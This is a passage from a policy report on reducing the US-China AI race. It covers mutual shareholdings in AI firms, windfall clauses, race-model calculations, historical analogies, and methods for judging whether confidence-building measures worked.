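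If China stayed out of the project, it could receive a share of the equity and restricted access to models in return for not training frontier systems. This is close to Stafford and Trager's cash deal. China would fall further behind each year, and the project would have less and less reason to keep its promise. The promise would be more credible if the project also handed over older models on a schedule.

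Forethought takes its proposed voting rules from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. Intelsat is weaker evidence that rivals can do so, because the Soviet Union stayed out and helped to found a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

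A laboratory of middle powers would mainly protect its members from dependence on American or Chinese models. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Chips are scarcer, as the G7 rich democracies other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, about 7% of the American total. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028.

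Governments have started to pool resources on a smaller scale. Canada joined Europe's shared supercomputer programme in October 2026, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. According to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, the programme has a budget of €8.2 billion, and the European Union hopes to raise another €30 billion for seven much larger AI data centres. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that Europe and Canada still depended on the United States for the largest clusters.

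If a middle-power laboratory reached the frontier, it would add a third competitor, and in most conditions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors increase the danger. A laboratory that concentrated on safety could avoid this. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero (2026), a Montreal laboratory that is developing an AI without goals of its own. The money is a fraction of the cost of a leading training run. LawZero expects its system to provide guardrails for other developers' models, so American and Chinese companies could both use it without either government trusting a laboratory run by its rival.

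## Taking stakes in each other's firms

Cross-ownership is less demanding than a joint laboratory, which would require two rival governments to merge their best teams. The companies stay separate, and each side's government, funds or firms buy shares in the other side's companies. If an American company wins the race, China receives part of the profits, and vice versa. This makes coming second less bad, which should weaken the temptation to skip safety work to win. How much it does so depends mainly on how much of the prize is money.

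### How a stake lowers the cost of losing

In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a side values winning at 1 and its rival's safe success at 1 minus enmity. Suppose each side owns a share a of the other's firms, so that the winner hands over a share a of the difference between winning and losing. If e is enmity, that difference is also e, and the payoffs become:

winner = 1 − ae

loser = 1 − e + ae

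Dividing both by 1 − ae makes winning worth 1 again without affecting what either side would choose. The loser then gets 1 minus a new, lower enmity:

new enmity = e(1 − 2a) / (1 − ae)

If enmity starts at 0.9 and each side takes a 25% stake in the other's firms, enmity falls to 0.58. If the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, so at a gap of 0.1 the leader's safety rises from 0.11 to 0.17.

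But much of what governments hope to gain from AI pays no dividends, including military strength, intelligence and the power to set rules for others. If only 30% of the prize is money, a 25% stake transfers 7.5% of the difference between winning and losing. Enmity then falls only to 0.82, and safety at a gap of 0.1 rises only to 0.12. The risk of disaster at three different gaps is:

| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.8 |
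|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 89% | 56% | 11% |
| 25% stakes, 30% of the prize is money | 88% | 51% | 2% |
| 25% stakes, all of the prize is money | 83% | 31% | 0% |

Even if each side owned half of the other's firms, enmity would fall only to 0.73, assuming 30% of the prize is money. These figures are illustrative, and the 30% is a guess.

Most of the safety gain comes from the laggard's stake in the leader, because the leader's safety depends on how tempted the laggard is to overtake it. If the whole prize is again money and the gap is 0.1, a 25% stake held only by the laggard would raise safety from 0.11 to 0.15, while one held only by the leader would barely change it. As long as the United States is ahead, Chinese ownership of American firms would therefore reduce the danger much more than American ownership of Chinese firms, though Washington would also find it harder to accept.

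Buying shares can also change the gap, because a company that issues new shares can spend the money on chips and staff. If American investment helped Chinese firms narrow the gap from 0.1 to 0.08, and 30% of the prize was money, safety would fall to 0.10, lower than with no stakes. Buying existing shares from other investors mostly avoids this problem, although any rise in the share price would still help the company raise money later.

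### Who should hold the shares

There appears to be no detailed proposal for the United States and China to take stakes in each other's AI companies. The closest idea is in Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies, probably American, would develop artificial general intelligence (AI with general human abilities) and sell shares to investors worldwide. Rival governments could buy shares too, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom writes that he does not have very high confidence in the model and wants people to be able to compare it with other options.

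In Bostrom's model, a Chinese stake in the leading American firms would raise safety even if Americans owned no part of a Chinese company. By the arithmetic above, at a gap of 0.1, a 20% stake would raise safety from 0.11 to 0.14 if the prize were all money, and to 0.12 if 30% of it were money.

A stake can reduce racing only if its owner has some influence over the decision to race, and private investors may have too little. American investors have for years held large stakes in ByteDance, a major AI developer and the Chinese parent of TikTok. TikTok has said that global institutional investors own about 60% of ByteDance. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 2024 to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, which put the investors' money at risk but not the US government's.

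A state fund would pass the gain directly to the government, but state ownership creates a conflict of interest. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may hesitate to intervene against it over safety. Zhang is writing about governments and their own national companies, but the same would be true of a foreign stake. If a Chinese state fund owned 20% of an American laboratory, a joint agreement to delay a dangerous model might cost China billions of dollars.

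Bostrom also wants members of the political and economic elite in each country to invest personally, so that they have reason to defend the company's property rights. Such investments could easily look like bribery. If a Chinese official who owned shares in OpenAI argued for a slower Chinese programme, colleagues would have good reason to doubt the argument.

Companies could instead swap shares with each other. The managers who decide whether to skip a safety test would then own part of the competitor they fear. But competition authorities might suspect a cartel, and the governments would still have military reasons to hurry.

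A stake in one company is a poor hedge when several are close to the lead. If China owned 25% of one of three equally strong American laboratories, it could expect only about 8% of the American winnings. With a fund that held shares in all the leading developers, an investor would not have to guess the winner. Shares in chip makers would be a worse hedge, because they gain value when both sides build faster.

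### Votes and information

The calculation above depends only on the money, so shares without votes would be enough, and the host government would find them much easier to accept. Bostrom suggests separating profits from control by issuing several classes of shares, for example with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone in the world could buy the first class, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

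A rival that fears how the winner will use a powerful system may care more about shareholder votes than about dividends. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* recommends sharing control, but the owners then have to agree on what the system should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that if two nations can't agree on a policy for a jointly owned system, each may prefer to build its own, which could start the arms race they were trying to avoid.

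Shareholders without votes are easy to cheat. A laboratory could license its best model to a sister company for one dollar, or supply its own government at cost, and then report no profit. The agreement could give foreign shareholders a veto over such deals but no influence over research. It would also have to define a fair price for military use, because a model that gave the US armed forces a large advantage might earn its developer very little.

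Investors normally receive audited accounts, which would show a rival how much a laboratory spends on computing power and staff. The accounts could serve as a declaration of that spending, checked by auditors. There is a precedent for letting a rival inspect audit records. China refused for years to let American inspectors see the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove the companies from American exchanges, China agreed to inspections in Hong Kong. The inspectors examined the auditors' work, not the companies' technology.

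An auditor from a third country could inspect an AI firm's detailed accounts and give the foreign shareholder only the totals. Technical briefings and board seats would reveal far more, and a government that wanted to spy would value them more than the dividends.

### Custody and seizure

A stake reduces racing only if the laggard expects the leader to pay after winning, when the leader might be strong enough to ignore any court. If each side thinks there is a 50% chance of payment, a 25% stake has the same effect as a 12.5% stake that is certain to pay. If money is also only 30% of the prize, enmity falls only from 0.9 to 0.86.

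The two governments could leave the shares with a custodian in a third country, such as a bank in Singapore. This would make it harder for the holder's enemies to seize the share certificates, but the company's home government could still cancel the shares or block dividends. The custodian's government might also take sides. In 2022 the European Union froze about €200 billion of Russian central bank assets, most of them at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium.

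Mutual holdings offer another protection, since each side can retaliate against the other's property. The dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands, shows how this might work. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company's major decisions. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short of basic chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Retaliation probably contributed to the suspension, but it worked by interrupting supplies that other industries needed at once, and the loss of some shares would create less pressure.

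The two sides' firms would also differ greatly in value. Suppose the leading American AI companies are worth ten times as much as the Chinese ones. An exchange of equal value might give the United States 25% of the Chinese firms and China 2.5% of the American firms. At a gap of 0.1, that exchange would raise safety only from 0.11 to 0.12, even if the whole prize were money, because the laggard would hold the smaller percentage share.

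Bostrom lists several ways to make seizure harder. Governments could promise in laws or treaties not to nationalise the company, and the company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would shut down if two-thirds of the group stopped sending signed messages. These measures would make a promise to foreign shareholders more believable, but Washington might see the last one as a foreign veto over an important military technology.

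Ordinary investment law offers little protection for these stakes. The United States and China began negotiating an investment treaty in 2008 but never concluded one, so a Chinese fund that lost its shares could not use such a treaty to take the US government to arbitration.

If the arrangement did survive, trading in the shares might give warning of a confrontation. A Chinese fund that suddenly sold its American AI shares could be preparing for one, but it might also just need cash, so the two sides would do better to agree on a notice period for large sales.

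### Giving the profits to a common cause

Rivals that refuse to own stakes in each other's firms could instead promise the profits to somebody else. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a "windfall clause", a commitment to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. They mainly wanted to distribute the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the clause would also make companies more careful.

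They added the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a share p of its profits. Each company also has a "donation enmity", d, which measures how it feels about the money going to the chosen causes. At 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The pledge reduces the enmity that drives the race to:

new enmity = e(1 − p) / (1 − pd)

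The pledge works because the winner keeps less and the loser also sees some value in the donations. When donation enmity is 0.4, pledging half the profits lowers enmity from 0.9 to 0.56. At a gap of 0.1, this raises the leader's safety from 0.11 to 0.18, about the same as with mutual stakes of 25%.

A much larger pledge would make the leader take full precautions. In the same example, the leader would have to give away 93% of its profits, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.11 to 0.63 because its own system would no longer risk a disaster.

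Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, for example because there are many competitors or enmity is high. Companies that sign early do not yet know who will lead. In a race between two such companies, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, both gain from pledging all their profits if donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. Companies that sign late know how far ahead the leader is, so they can choose the smallest pledge that makes the leader take full precautions. If the leader is not already doing so, such a pledge benefits everyone whenever donation enmity is 0.5 or less, and often when it is higher.

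A company that signed early might later want a smaller pledge, but would rarely prefer no clause at all. A leader so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway has nothing to gain from the clause. The clause would take effect only after every competitor had joined, to keep companies from waiting for others to sign first.

A windfall clause between the United States and China would have the advantage that neither country's money entered the other's laboratories. Finding causes that both governments valued would be difficult. Beijing might see donations by a Californian foundation as another form of American influence, so the two governments would probably find it easier to agree on research on infectious diseases or a fund with a board from many countries.

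The clause has the same limits as cross-ownership. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the whole prize, which could include market share or economic power as well as money. If only 30% of the prize is money, pledging all of that money in the example above would raise safety to 0.14 instead of 1. The researchers leave cross-border agreements to later work and acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

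Research on versions that pay competitors directly is still early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists sharing windfalls between companies as one possible way to make AI less of a winner-takes-all contest. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* mentions a global fund or bond that would acquire shares in AI and so spread the gains among many countries.

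### Investment and conflict between countries

The models assume that a financial interest in the rival changes a government's behaviour. Researchers have tested a related idea, that countries with more foreign investment fight less, but their evidence concerns military disputes, which are only loosely related to racing.

Bussmann (2010), in *Foreign direct investment and militarized international conflict*, studied the years from 1980 to 2000 and found that larger inflows and stocks of foreign investment lowered the risk of a fatal dispute. Investors also avoid countries at war, which could produce the same pattern, so Bussmann estimated the effects in both directions together, and the result held. However, the investment data did not cover pairs of countries, as Ito (2025) points out in *Trade and War, Revisited*. The finding suggests that a country with a lot of foreign capital has reason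 to avoid war, but it doesn't show that two particular rivals are safer if they own stakes in each other's companies.

*Foreign Direct Investment and Territorial Disputes* (Lee and Mitchell, 2012) comes closer, because it includes investment between the two countries in a dispute. More of this investment did not stop countries from making new territorial claims, but it made existing disputes less likely to escalate to serious violence. The effect was stronger between countries that had already taken military action over the same issue. Stakes in each other's AI firms might similarly give Washington and Beijing a reason to handle an incident calmly, while they went on competing as hard as before.

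*The Impact of Foreign Direct Investment on International Conflict* (Polachek, Seiglie and Xiang, 2007) also concludes that lower barriers to capital can promote peace. There is also some evidence that countries with more foreign investment spend less on their armed forces. Military spending is a closer parallel to an AI race than the outbreak of a dispute is.

Friendly countries find it easier to invest in each other. *Does Geopolitical Tension Affect Bilateral Foreign Direct Investment?* (Husain, 2026) used about 39,700 yearly observations of country pairs from 2016 to 2023. Across pairs, geopolitical distance was associated with 13.5% less investment, but changes in tension within a pair explained little. Existing investments may therefore survive a rise in tension, but part of the link between investment and peace probably exists because countries choose to invest in friendly partners.

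Research on trade has larger datasets and sometimes better methods. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* estimates how trade affected conflict from 1962 to 2014, using the falling cost of air transport relative to shipping, which affected some pairs of countries more than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. It finds that trade substantially reduced the likelihood and intensity of conflict.

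Ito found a smaller effect with data from 1976 to 2014. Doubling trade was associated with a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in the chance of a dispute, and disputes made up 0.44% of the observations. The link was weak or almost absent if one of the countries was authoritarian. Ito's explanation is that voters can punish an elected government for damaging a valuable relationship, whereas the Chinese Communist Party does not have to win elections. If so, trade is unlikely to do much to prevent disputes between the United States and China.

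The type of business also matters. Souva (2002), in *Essays on Interdependence, Institutions, and International Conflict*, found that investment promotes peace but that trade in strategic goods between unfriendly states raises the risk of conflict. Shares in an AI company are an investment in a strategic good, so it is hard to know which finding applies.

Foreign ownership may protect a particular site without bringing wider peace. Shim (2024), in *The Restraining Effects of Foreign Direct Investment on Armed Conflict*, reports that separatists in Ukraine's Donbas region attacked Ukrainian-owned mines but spared the area around a German company's facility. *Armed Conflict and the Location of Extractive Foreign Direct Investment* (2025) makes the same argument about mines in general. A rival might likewise hesitate to sabotage a data centre it partly owned, but still build a larger one at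 home.

Russia and Europe had large holdings in each other before 2022. The British company BP owned almost 20% of the Russian oil company Rosneft, and Rosneft owned parts of several German refineries. These holdings did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine. BP gave up its stake and wrote off more than $20 billion, while Germany put Rosneft's German subsidiaries under state trusteeship. Ukraine had already lost investment after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *The Impact of Conflict on Foreign Investments* (Grover and Vézina, 2026) estimates the loss at about 10,000 jobs a year. The costs of conflict were therefore visible, but they did not deter Russia because its government valued other goals more.

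### Common owners and competing firms

In economic theory, rival companies may compete less when the same investors own shares in both, because those investors gain little when one company takes business from the other.

The evidence that common ownership raises prices is weak. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that it had raised American air fares by about 3 to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airlines in 2022 and concluded that this result came from the way the original measure used market shares, not from common ownership. Other researchers studied breakfast cereals and found that each producer set its prices as if to maximize only its own profits.

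Research and development is a better comparison for an AI race. In a 2023 study of drug startups, Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor found that venture capital funds with stakes in competing startups tended to hold back projects at the one that was behind, as cross-ownership is supposed to do. The effect was stronger when the fund owned a larger stake and when the competing projects were similar.

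Those funds had powers that a foreign government would lack. They could withhold the next round of money, and many had seats on the board. They also cared only about financial returns. A Chinese state fund with non-voting shares in OpenAI could not slow OpenAI down. For the stake to help, it would have to give Beijing enough reason to slow DeepSeek or Moonshot, and Beijing has many reasons besides profit to support those firms.

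Common ownership can also encourage research. If one company's discoveries help another, an investor who has stakes in both captures more of the benefit. In AI this could mean more spending on shared safety methods, or faster progress at all the firms.

### Explosives and armour before 1914

British and German arms manufacturers shared owners before the First World War. In 1886 Alfred Nobel and his partners placed competing British and German explosives companies under one London holding company, the Nobel-Dynamite Trust, so its shareholders profited from both. Armour makers including Vickers of Britain and Krupp of Germany held shares in the Harvey United Steel Company, which from 1901 managed patents for hardened plate and shared the licence fees.

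The naval race between the two countries went ahead regardless. Germany expanded its fleet plans repeatedly between 1898 and 1912, and Britain responded by building more battleships. The shares belonged to investors and companies, so they did little to change what either government stood to lose. They may even have made matters worse, because a shareholder who earned a fee on armour plate for both navies would have lost money if the governments had agreed to stop building.

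The holdings were also easy to divide. In 1915 British and German investors separated the Nobel companies along national lines. After the war, Krupp claimed royalties for a fuse patent that Vickers had used in British shells.

Like the armour makers, AI companies get much of their income from customers who want the newest system before a competitor has it. A stake that pays out from current sales would therefore reward racing. Owners would have more reason to be cautious if most of their shares' value came from profits many years away, which a disaster would destroy.

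### The European Coal and Steel Community

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, and the Community operated from 1952 until 2002.

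The Community pooled some powers of government but left the mines and steelworks with their existing owners. Its High Authority could fine companies, tax their output, limit production in a crisis and require them to report investment plans in advance. Each country could see whether another was expanding the industries needed for weapons, and had a say in decisions about those industries. This arrangement is closer to ARCHES's idea of shared control than to a shareholding.

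France and Germany have not fought since they formed the European Coal and Steel Community, but they had other reasons to keep the peace. Germany had lost the war and was divided, American and other allied troops were stationed there, and both countries feared the Soviet Union. The United States also strongly supported the plan for the Community. The Community probably helped two countries that had already decided to stop fighting. The United States and China have made no such decision about AI, and neither has a stronger ally that could press it to accept a common authority.

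### Iran's share of a uranium plant

Iran's stake in Eurodif shows what can happen to a minority owner of a sensitive technology. France and several partners founded the company in 1973 to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10%. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant France was building at Tricastin, and expected a tenth of the enriched uranium in return.

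After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its nuclear contracts and stopped its payments. It later asked for the uranium, but France refused to supply it. The two countries argued over the loan until a 1991 settlement, under which France repaid it with interest. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but had no right to any uranium.

Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it neither enriched uranium nor the ability to produce it. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home, although Iran had other motives for its programme, which it kept partly secret until 2002. A state that buys a stake expecting a product, but receives only a financial claim, may conclude that it needs its own plant.

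For AI, the equivalent would be a Chinese fund owning part of an American laboratory while the US government barred Chinese customers from using the laboratory's models. Bostrom expects that fear of such restrictions could lead rival states to continue their own projects even if they owned large stakes and trusted Washington to respect their property. He writes that, at present, a chance to invest would not persuade them to stop, though it might make their efforts smaller or less urgent. A stake could be more persuasive if it came with guaranteed access to the company's civilian models, including a right to run an older version on computers in China.

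### What current law allows

American law would block most versions of cross-ownership. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. Bostrom notes that it can stop a foreign investor from gaining control of a company, and sometimes from buying a significant minority stake. It can also limit an investor's votes and access to information. Since 2018 its powers have covered even small stakes in companies with critical technology, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or non-public technical information.

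In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to use CFIUS to restrict Chinese investment in American technology. In the same order he still welcomed passive investment from all foreigners, if the shares carried no votes or influence and gave no access to technical information. A small Chinese stake on those terms therefore remains possible in theory, but a Chinese state fund that tried to buy 20% of a leading laboratory would almost certainly fail.

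Since January 2025 the US Treasury has prohibited Americans from making many private investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use or mass surveillance, or that train models with more than 10^25 operations. Most developers near the frontier probably exceed that threshold. The rules generally exempt publicly traded shares that give the buyer no special rights. In December 2025 Congress wrote controls on outbound investment into law and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations.

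China has its own barriers. Since 2021 it has required a security review before foreigners can take control of companies in important information technology. It also restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so companies such as Alibaba sell foreigners shares in an offshore holding company that controls the Chinese business through contracts. It is uncertain whether Chinese courts would enforce those contracts in a serious dispute. Zhang describes a system in which the state attracts companies with subsidies and then strictly controls whether they can leave. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining the purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, by the American company Meta.

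Investment used to be much freer. Researchers at Georgetown University found that 167 American investors took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, about 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in the period, though the total includes money from investors in other countries. Competition between the two countries intensified during the same years, but this is only weak evidence against cross-ownership as a confidence-building measure, because the money came from private funds and few of the holdings gave either government a direct interest in the other's success. Some American critics worried that the investments were helping a rival catch up.

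A few mixed holdings have survived or appeared more recently. The Chinese AI developers Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which opened them to foreign buyers. The same month, the Chinese company ByteDance completed the transfer of TikTok's American business to a joint venture. It was allowed to keep a stake of just under 20%, but only after American investors and their partners had taken control.

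Both governments have become more interested in owning stakes in their own countries' AI companies. Zhang reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI and other laboratories, while China's national AI fund, which started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), was close to investing in DeepSeek. These plans could make cross-ownership more effective, because more of the financial gains would go to the governments that decide how fast to race. But they would give each government another reason to want its own companies to win.

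Current politics might allow a small trial at most. Each government could let one of the other's pension funds buy up to 1% of its listed AI companies, in non-voting shares held by a custodian that both governments accepted. If 30% of the prize were money, such stakes would lower enmity only from 0.900 to 0.897, far too little to affect the race. But the trial could show whether dividends kept arriving during a dispute, whether the auditors could do their work, and whether either government used the shares as a weapon at the first opportunity.

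## Judging whether the measures have reduced racing

It would be hard to check whether shareholdings, shared research or regular inspections had slowed the race. Supporters could point to a few quiet years as evidence, but those years might have been quiet anyway.

### Choosing the outcome

Evaluators can look at accidents, crises, wars, arsenals or the speed of development. Most of these are poor indicators of racing, and a confidence-building measure may improve one without changing the others.

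If a new channel requires companies to report intrusions by their agents, the accident count will probably rise in the first year, even if the agents are behaving better. Wars are too rare to be a useful indicator. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so the absence of war can't show which of their confidence-building measures worked. A count of wars also leaves out near disasters, such as the one in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

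Growing arsenals can be a sign of racing, but governments also buy weapons for wars they are already fighting or to please domestic manufacturers. Similarly, an AI laboratory may speed up development because chips have become cheaper or customers are impatient. An evaluator has to isolate how much of the buildup or acceleration is a response to the rival.

The starting level of racing in AI is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that the US government has let Nvidia ship some advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. If that is right, finding little Chinese racing after an agreement would not show that the agreement had reduced it, because there was little beforehand. The paper also warns that believing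 in a race could start one, so the level of racing might change during negotiations.

### Why countries that sign look more peaceful

Rivals often sign agreements when their relations are already improving, so a simple comparison makes the agreement appear to have caused the improvement. In the following invented example, signing has no effect.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals, with relations easing in 50 and hardening in the other 50. Of the easing pairs, 40 sign a confidence-building measure, and 10% have a dispute whether or not they sign. Of the hardening pairs, 10 sign, and 40% have a dispute whether or not they sign.

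| | Easing pairs | Hardening pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 4 disputes in 40 pairs | 4 disputes in 10 pairs | 8 in 50, or 16% |
| Did not sign | 1 dispute in 10 pairs | 16 disputes in 40 pairs | 17 in 50, or 34% |

Pairs of rivals that signed the measure have fewer than half as many disputes as pairs that didn't, even though the measure had no effect. The difference disappears when an evaluator compares signers with non-signers separately among pairs whose relations were easing and pairs whose relations were hardening.

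Selection can also make a useless measure look harmful. Some rivals sign because they are frightened, as Washington and Moscow were when they set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If 40 of the hardening pairs and only 10 of the easing pairs had signed, the figures would be reversed, with disputes in 34% of signing pairs and 16% of the others.

Comparing signers with non-signers can also exaggerate a real effect. If signing halved the chance of a dispute in the original example, 8% of signers would have disputes, compared with 34% of non-signers. Signing would appear to prevent about three-quarters of disputes when it prevented half.

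The remedy is to compare similar pairs of rivals, but this requires knowing which were already becoming friendlier. Governments hide their intentions, and historians may learn them only decades later, if at all.

### A dataset of 303 measures

*Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues at the University of Tübingen in Germany, records measures between 125 pairs of countries with a history of rivalry. It covers 1945 to 2006 and contains 5,959 observations, each for one pair in one year. Of the 303 measures, 187 are bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations.

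The dataset grades each measure from 1 to 5 for expected effectiveness:

1. A single exchange of information, such as a declaration of peaceful intentions.
2. A single restriction on behaviour, such as withdrawing troops from a border.
3. Repeated exchanges of information. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is at this level.
4. Repeated restrictions with verification, as in the 1991 nuclear agreement between Argentina and Brazil.
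5. Joint defence or foreign policy, as in NATO.

The grades are based on the theory that a government's signal is more convincing when the government gives up more to send it. They don't measure whether any measure worked, so a grade of 4 for inspections isn't evidence that inspections calm rivals. The manual mentions a study by Hasenclever, Bernauer and Kamis, then under review, whose title describes CBMs as the "missing link" in the peace between democracies. The study appears to be unpublished, and it was about peace rather than racing.

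The dataset would need some changes before anyone used it to study racing. It includes weapons bans and military alliances, which do far more than inform or reassure. It leaves out purely economic measures, such as shareholdings, and informal arrangements with no treaty or founding document. In most cases it also treats a measure as continuing once both countries have signed, so a state that stopped supplying data, as Russia later did under the Vienna Document, would still count as taking part.

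A researcher could compare the yearly military spending of each pair of rivals that signed confidence-building measures with that of a similar pair that had not, following both for five years. The pairs would be matched on spending growth and the number of recent disputes. A slowdown only among the signers would be the best historical evidence yet that these measures reduce arms racing, though the researcher couldn't rule out that the signers had privately decided to slow down first.

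### The most careful study of a treaty

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used this kind of matching in 2016 to study the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

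Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is stronger than earlier studies suggested. They counted 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, most such studies have two problems. Few countries have ever sought the bomb, and their programmes were secret, so historians disagree about when some started and ended. Recoding a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

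The harder problem is that countries choose whether to join the treaty. Some never wanted a bomb and joined for the civil nuclear technology. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In a third group, a new leader wanted a bomb but couldn't leave the treaty without revealing the plan. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, yet all three appear in the data as members without weapons. Each country also has reason to claim that it never wanted a bomb.

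Matching can account for what a government wants only as far as researchers can observe it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unobserved factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, which makes a real effect likely. CSIS still doubts that statistics can settle the question.

The finding applies to AI only to a limited extent, because the treaty is a ban on development rather than a confidence-building measure. The study is also about whether countries entered a race, and the United States and China are already building advanced AI.

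### When European arms agreements lasted

European states have signed at least 22 agreements since 1919 to limit conventional forces or remove them from particular places. In one assessment, based mainly on how long each agreement lasted and whether its members went to war, 13 were full successes, five were partial successes and four were failures.

Agreements about particular places did well, such as the demilitarisation of Spitsbergen and the Åland Islands, which has lasted about a century. Treaties in which rival great powers capped their national forces did worse. None of the naval treaties of the 1930s, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles or the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe was a full success. Three of the four outright failures had no independent body to carry out the agreement.

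We can't safely conclude that an independent body makes an agreement last. Agreements with such a body may last because governments are more willing to hand authority to outsiders when they already intend to comply, or because the concessions are easier, since rivals give up an Arctic archipelago more readily than a fleet. Similar designs have also had different results. The agreements for Kosovo in 1999, Georgia in 2008 and eastern Ukraine in 2015 all combined outside monitors with local restrictions on forces, but only the one for Ukraine collapsed into a full-scale war.

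How long an agreement lasts is also a weak measure of racing, since one that requires nothing of its parties could last forever. The 1987 missile treaty counts as only a partial success because it ended in 2019, even though the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it.

### Cold War warheads

The best available way to judge whether CBMs slowed the nuclear arms race is to compare the size of the superpowers' stockpiles with the dates of the main measures. The clearest test would compare the superpowers with identical ones without CBMs, which is impossible. The American figures below come from declassified government counts. The Soviet ones are outside estimates, which differ by several thousand for the later years.

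| Year | Measure | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | About 28,000 | About 4,000 |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | About 27,000 | About 14,000 |
| 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | About 28,000 | About 19,000 |
| 1986 | Stockholm Document | About 23,000 | About 40,000 |

The combined number of American and Soviet nuclear warheads roughly doubled between the hotline and the Stockholm Document. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) puts the peak at more than 60,000, in 1986. Confidence-building measures did not stop the buildup. They may have slowed it, had no effect, or made a large arsenal feel safer to own, and these figures are consistent with all three.

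The American total fell partly because the United States retired many short-range weapons, even as it made its long-range forces more powerful. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, so both countries put several warheads on each missile, and the number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Anyone counting only launchers would have wrongly concluded that the race had stopped.

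The timing of the peak is weak evidence that CBMs slowed the arms race. Both stockpiles shrank in the years after Stockholm, and by 1994 the United States had about 11,000 warheads. But the Stockholm rules covered troops and exercises, and the Soviet government changed course for other reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending to help a struggling economy and to improve relations with the West. His government accepted inspections at Stockholm and missile cuts a year later. The same decision probably led to both, as in the invented pairs whose relations were already easing.

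### Experiments on races

In an experiment, researchers decide which players may communicate or see what their rivals are doing, which removes selection bias. But the players are volunteers competing for small sums of money.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the experiment closest to AI. The researchers paired participants online as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the company furthest ahead won a prize.

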